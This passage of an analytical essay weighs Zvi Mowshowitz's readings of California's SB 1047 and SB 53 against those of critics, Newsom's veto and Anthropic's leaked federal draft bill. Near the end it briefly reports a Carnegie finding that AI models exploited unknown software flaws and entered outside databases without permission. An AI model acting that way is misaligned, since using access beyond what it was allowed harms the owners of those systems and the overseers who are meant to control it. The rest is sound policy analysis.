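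He is less fair about the burden on companies. He dismisses Lehane's concern for small developers by pointing to the $500 million threshold and the absence of outside audits, but the legislature made both changes after Lehane wrote. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates the then-current version to 17 July, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the later changes.

| | When Lehane wrote | As enacted |
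|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

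A company with $300 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have faced the full duties under the July text, but faces only the lighter ones under the enacted law. Lehane's complaint therefore had more basis in August than it appeared to have in September. It was still a weak argument on behalf of startups, because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added the $100 million threshold in July to avoid overburdening them. The comparison with the environmental law also fails, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

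The enacted law contains a small part of what Lehane wanted. Section 22757.13 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of California's rules on reporting incidents. The federal standard has to be at least roughly as strict, and a developer that chooses it but fails to meet it has broken California law. Developers must still publish a framework and model reports. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Lehane later said that OpenAI had "worked to improve SB 53" and that the final version offered a clearer path to harmonizing state and federal standards. The law does contain such a path for incident reports, but a reader can't tell from the text whether OpenAI's lobbying put it there.

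The Chamber of Progress also criticized SB 53 for a provision that was not in the 2 September text. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of that text, quotes the association's complaint about an "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold". The text had thresholds only for computing operations and revenue. The association may have been working from an older draft. The legislature amended the bill again on 5 September, and the committee warned the following week that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

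### A claim that the text does not settle

SB 1047's definition of critical harm lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight. The fourth item is "other grave harms to public safety and security" of "comparable severity". Mowshowitz quotes this item in the Guide but leaves it out of his summary underneath.

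One reader of the Guide imagined Governor Newsom seeing an offensive political image made by Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, and telling the Attorney General to shut Grok down. The reader feared that a sympathetic court could stretch "other grave harms" to cover misinformation without ignoring the law, in a state where one party holds power and has little reason to restrain itself. The bill's instruction to construe it liberally strengthens this argument, as does the Attorney General's power to seek an order before any harm occurs, because a company might censor its model to avoid the fight. Even if the US Supreme Court eventually struck the law down, the company would have spent years being careful.

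Mowshowitz replied that the courts would apply the law as written, and that he would happily bet on it. An offensive image is far less severe than mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Courts also commonly read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the listed items. The state would also have had to show that the model caused or materially enabled the harm. Mowshowitz thought Newsom would have better luck declaring some kind of emergency under existing law than invoking SB 1047.

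They never settled on a bet. The reader proposed one on whether the Board of Frontier Models would issue guidance about topics such as misinformation, and someone pointed out in another comment that guidance nobody has to follow is very different from a judge holding a company liable. The reader's prediction was plausible, but betting on it wouldn't have tested what Mowshowitz had said about courts.

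Mowshowitz has much the better argument about the image itself. A harder case is a swindler who uses a model to write thousands of convincing messages saying that a bank has failed, setting off a panic that costs people $600 million. No weapon is involved, nobody has hacked anything, and a human directs every step, so only the fourth item could apply. The loss is large enough, but lawyers could argue either way about whether a bank panic is a grave harm to "public safety and security". No court had to decide, because Newsom vetoed the bill. The question wouldn't arise under AGORA's text of SB 53, because its list of catastrophic risks is closed and doesn't include the swindle.

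## What the practice has achieved and where it falls short

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a widely read blog, is the best-documented case of someone who changed his mind about SB 1047. In Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill*, he says he was sceptical at first because he distrusts California's legislature and because people on Twitter said the bill would ban open-source AI. After Mowshowitz's posts of spring 2024, he called it a pretty good bill and supported it. He also read the text himself, and objected to a clause that told developers not to begin training if an unreasonable risk remained, since they can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. But he distrusted the legislature and didn't doubt that advanced AI could be dangerous, so he was easier to persuade than someone who doubted both.

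The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just finished two years on leave at OpenAI, endorsed the bill once both houses had passed it. His *In Support of SB 1047* directs readers to Mowshowitz's posts and to explainers in TechCrunch and Vox. This shows that the posts were circulating, but not that they changed Aaronson's mind.

A commenter on Aaronson's post who admitted to not having read the law relied on Mowshowitz's short summary instead, which Mowshowitz tells people not to do, and missed part of the burden on developers as a result. The commenter quoted the summary and asked whether the developer of an open model would have to assess everything that others could make from it with $9.9 million of fine-tuning. Another commenter pointed out from the bill's text that the $10 million limit applied only to fine-tuning, and that the original developer also remained responsible for copies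 that people had modified in other ways or combined with other software, however much they spent. The short summary mentions only fine-tuning.

The informal survey described earlier, in which most people weren't confident that the $100 million threshold was fixed, is weak evidence. Mowshowitz reports it secondhand, without the sample size or the question. It also predates the Guide, so it can't show whether the Guide helped. If anything, it suggests that six months of his posts had not reached most of the people in the debate.

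Anthropic's reading of SB 1047 had a clearer effect on the bill than Mowshowitz's did. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, described it in a post on X in December 2026, and a Chinese translation of the post is in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He recalls spending hours a day for several weeks rereading the bill, asking other companies about their concerns and studying sceptics such as Dean Ball. He then wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, many of which the legislature adopted. Mowshowitz had called in May for a cut-off on derivative models, and the final bill had one. But Alexander had asked for a similar change, so it is hard to credit either of them.

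### The veto

In his veto message, which Mowshowitz reprints, Governor Newsom mainly objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored where a system was used. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Newsom wanted regulation to follow evidence about how AI systems were developing, but he accepted that California might have to act alone and that safety protocols should be mandatory.

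In his veto message, Newsom repeats none of the popular false claims about SB 1047. He doesn't mention prison, a ban on open models or officials lowering the threshold. His central complaint, that the bill regulated models by their size rather than their use, describes it correctly.

Newsom's remark about basic functions is the closest he comes to misreading the bill, because it blurs who would have had duties under it. If a bank had used a covered model to answer customers' questions, the bank would have had no duties, and the developer's duties would have been the same whatever the bank did with the model. Mowshowitz's answer is also wrong. He writes that the bill only concerned whether a model was safe to release, and that after release "you're in the clear", but the developer would still have faced yearly audits and had to report safety incidents.

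Mowshowitz doesn't believe that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for being too narrow. Weeks before the veto, Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect", and a broader bill would have been harder to sign. Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 the following year supports Mowshowitz's view, because if leaving out small models had been his reason for vetoing SB 1047, he would have had much the same reason to veto SB 53.

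Amodei has a simpler explanation for the veto of SB 1047. He says all the large AI companies detested the bill, and Anthropic concluded early on that it would almost certainly fail unless at least one of them became neutral. Mowshowitz allows that lobbyists may also have misled Newsom in private, but the veto makes sense even if nobody misread the bill. The bill failed despite public support. An AIPI poll, which Ball had helped to word neutrally, found 62% in favour and 25% against, though Mowshowitz concedes that most voters had hardly thought about it.

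Mowshowitz's close knowledge of SB 1047 didn't help him predict what would follow it. After the veto, he wrote that it was probably the most "light touch" bill anyone would ever get, and he feared that California would turn to regulating particular uses of AI. The later SB 53 was much lighter, and it still regulates the developers of large models.

### Whether he applies the rule evenly

Mowshowitz wants strong rules for frontier models, but he also finds fault with some regulation. When Ball warned against AB 3211, the California watermarking bill, Mowshowitz read it and agreed with him. He also criticized AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets. He quotes the list of required disclosures and points out that a company that had scraped YouTube without permission would have to admit it,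 which would make the company much easier to sue. However, neither bill dealt with catastrophic risk, so criticizing them hardly conflicted with his support for strong frontier-model rules.

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to congressional offices. Anthropic had cautiously supported SB 1047 and shares many of Mowshowitz's fears about AI. Mowshowitz published a critical reading of the draft the next day. Three days later, he answered a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, point by point in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

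Cimino said that Congress should preempt state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and then only narrowly. The draft left states free to legislate on child protection and whistleblowers, and preserved their common law on liability. Anthropic wanted it to make clear that states could also set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. Mowshowitz thought this change would improve the draft but still leave it unacceptable, because the proposed federal standard wasn't very strong.

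Cimino and Mowshowitz disagreed most sharply about blocking dangerous models. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. The court could agree only if there was an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Cimino compared this to the government's emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, and said that courts should guard against abuse of such a large power. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, whereas some AI disasters would be permanent, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He added that even under the workplace safety law, a court can issue a temporary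 order without notifying the employer.

Cimino defended the risk thresholds by saying that they came straight from California law. The figures match SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, but SB 53 uses them to define the disasters a company has to plan for, while the draft used them to define what the government had to prove before a court would stop a model. A figure that is reasonable for the first purpose can be far too high for the second. Mowshowitz doesn't make this argument in his reply. He says that complaints about high thresholds are valid and were just as valid when he saw such thresholds as a compromise, but that the balance of power has since changed. He had supported the RAISE Act, which had a similar threshold. His objection is therefore partly about what safety advocates can now get, which he can't establish by reading the draft.

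Other critics reached similar conclusions. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, and argued that it might make a dangerous model even harder to block. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised revisions. Mowshowitz was thus willing to attack a company he often agrees with, but he did so alongside other safety advocates and because the draft was too weak. Rejecting a bill on catastrophic risk for being too strict would be stronger evidence of his fairness.

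Amodei admitted in his December post that he had not read the draft. He said it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a bill, and that he would have read every word twice if it had been. He took responsibility for Anthropic packaging the language to look like a complete bill and for making the preemption language too broad. Yet in 凤凰网's translation he also insists that what Anthropic advocates does not differ from what its published frameworks propose. The preemption language did differ, and Cimino had already said that Anthropic would change it to match the framework. Whatever Amodei intended, congressional offices had received the draft as an example of what his company wanted, so he had good reason to read it first.

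### Whether opponents were lying

Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic, in its position on blocking models, looked like it was choosing to put its business interests first. In the earlier Guide to SB 1047, he made the much more serious accusation that a16z and Meta were leading a "deeply dishonest" campaign to spread claims about the bill that they knew were false. Just before this, he granted that many objectors were genuinely confused and that others had misinformed many of them.

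Both descriptions could be true of different people. But comparing a claim with the bill can show only that the claim is false. Showing that someone lied also requires evidence of what they knew, such as an internal email or proof that they repeated the claim after someone showed them the clause.

Mowshowitz writes that anyone who says the shutdown duty would ban open models is "either misinformed or lying", and calls the claim "a huge tell". But making the claim doesn't show which of the two someone is. Alexander thought many people were lying about the bill, or at least badly misrepresenting it, but he admitted that the shutdown clause he had read was a little ambiguous. Asterisk had to ask the senator's office what it meant, so an honest reader could have misunderstood it that spring. By late August the wording was clearer and supporters had publicly corrected the claim, so a venture capital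 firm with its own lawyers had much less excuse for repeating it. Even then, the firm might have been careless rather than dishonest, since Mowshowitz himself misreported SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold and it would be silly to call that a lie.

People outside his camp give his accusation only partial support. Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse* opposed the bill and said that some of its critics had legitimate concerns about open-source AI, but conceded that not all of them "were great either". Amodei recalls that an unnamed investor made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill. His account is evidence of ruthless lobbying, but not that anyone lied about the bill's text.

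Mowshowitz has a better case against Newsom, because he compares the veto message with what Newsom had said a few weeks earlier. But he also reports that Ball thought at least some of Newsom's words were sincere.

Alexander suggested using SB 1047 to find out who was honest while it was still easy to check. Comparing people's claims with the bill's text is at least a good way to find out who is accurate. Someone who keeps getting clauses wrong is a poor guide to the next bill, whether or not they are lying.

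### Dean Ball's rebuttal

In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball recalls hurrying through dinner when the text of SB 1047 came out in February 2024 and staying up until one in the morning to read it. Mowshowitz criticized the resulting article as a "maximalist anti-realist reading" because Ball assumed that officials would enforce every word.

In a rebuttal in Hyperdimensional later that month, Ball said he knew of no other workable way to analyse a bill, especially one on a subject with so little case law. He argued that some laws are enforced to the letter, such as those governing the construction of American nuclear power plants, and that government agencies often stretch their powers. If officials enforce a law selectively, it matters who they are and what their politics are. Courts may eventually narrow a bad clause, but a young company can go bankrupt while it waits.

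Ball was right about developers' duties before training. Mowshowitz had said that he saw no precautionary rule at that stage, and that a developer who couldn't show in advance that a model was safe would simply have to certify it later. Ball quoted a clause listing nine duties such a developer would have in the meantime, including defending against sophisticated attackers, being able to shut the model down, and complying with all "covered guidance".

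Ball was wrong about perjury. He wrote that developers who were mistaken about a model's safety risked four years in prison. He then noted that perjury usually requires a knowing falsehood, but said he would still read the bill as written. A bill that uses the word "perjury" takes on its legal meaning, so under the bill as written, developers would not risk prison for being mistaken.

Ball found the clause on derivative models ambiguous but accepted Mowshowitz's reassuring interpretation for the sake of argument. Mowshowitz later decided that the definition was the bill's worst flaw, so Ball had conceded too much. Ball also corrected his own claim that the bill could effectively outlaw new open-source models, saying he should have specified foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other developers build on.

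Other points depended on forecasts. The February bill also covered models that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. Mowshowitz expected this to affect a few companies trying to compete with the biggest labs, such as Meta and the French developer Mistral. Ball expected many startups to reach that level as computation got cheaper, and pointed out that Mistral was a startup less than a year old, probably with fewer than 50 employees. The final bill largely removed this disagreement by covering only models that had cost a lot to train.

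The underlying disagreement was about values. Ball supported some regulation, and had proposed that developers of frontier models report to the government. But he thought that people should generally be free to try new ideas in the market, and that having many rules already didn't justify adding another. A reader who cares more about preventing a rare catastrophe could accept everything he says about the bill's wording and still support the bill.

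Ball had also criticized the Frontier Model Division. After the August amendments abolished it, Mowshowitz declared the worry about an overreaching regulator moot. Ball thought the division still existed "in all but name", because the Board of Frontier Models would issue guidance that was likely to become compulsory in practice. Each was now using the other's earlier method. Mowshowitz relied on the clause that made the guidance voluntary, though he had said in February that the state wouldn't enforce every word, while Ball, who had insisted on reading the bill as written, relied on a forecast of how officials and companies would behave.

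Ball's article on the amended bill also contains a misleading paraphrase. He says that critical harm includes giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which almost any model can be tricked into doing. Under the bill, an attack made with such instructions counted only if it did enough damage to meet the threshold for critical harm. His stronger point is that developers couldn't know in advance what a court would consider reasonable care.

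He also conceded that if AI models were already dangerous enough, the amended SB 1047 would be among the lightest ways to deal with them. He didn't think they were, but said he would change his mind if new evidence appeared. They mainly disagreed about how much evidence a legislature needs before it acts.

### What SB 53 leaves open

Some of that evidence has since appeared. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, finds that risks that used to be hypothetical are now documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, was one of the report's advisers. The report covers how California should put SB 53 into practice and lists several choices the state still has to make, although the law has been in force since January.

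Reading the statute can leave it unclear which companies the rules should apply to. The $500 million revenue threshold includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so whether it covers a small lab with a rich part-owner may depend on how the state treats their relationship. It can also be unclear how detailed a company's safety framework should be. If one company writes two sentences on how it tests for catastrophic risk and another writes forty pages, a reader can't be sure whether the state will accept both.

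California also has to decide how to sort through reports of AI incidents. The response to a developer's report depends on whether the Office of Emergency Services, which receives it, has people who can recognize the serious cases and follow them up. Alexander had said of SB 1047 that the same bill could be excellent or terrible depending on who interpreted it. Some of the people who will interpret SB 53 are now at work, including Michael Chen, a co-author of the Carnegie report, who has moved to the Office of Emergency Services.
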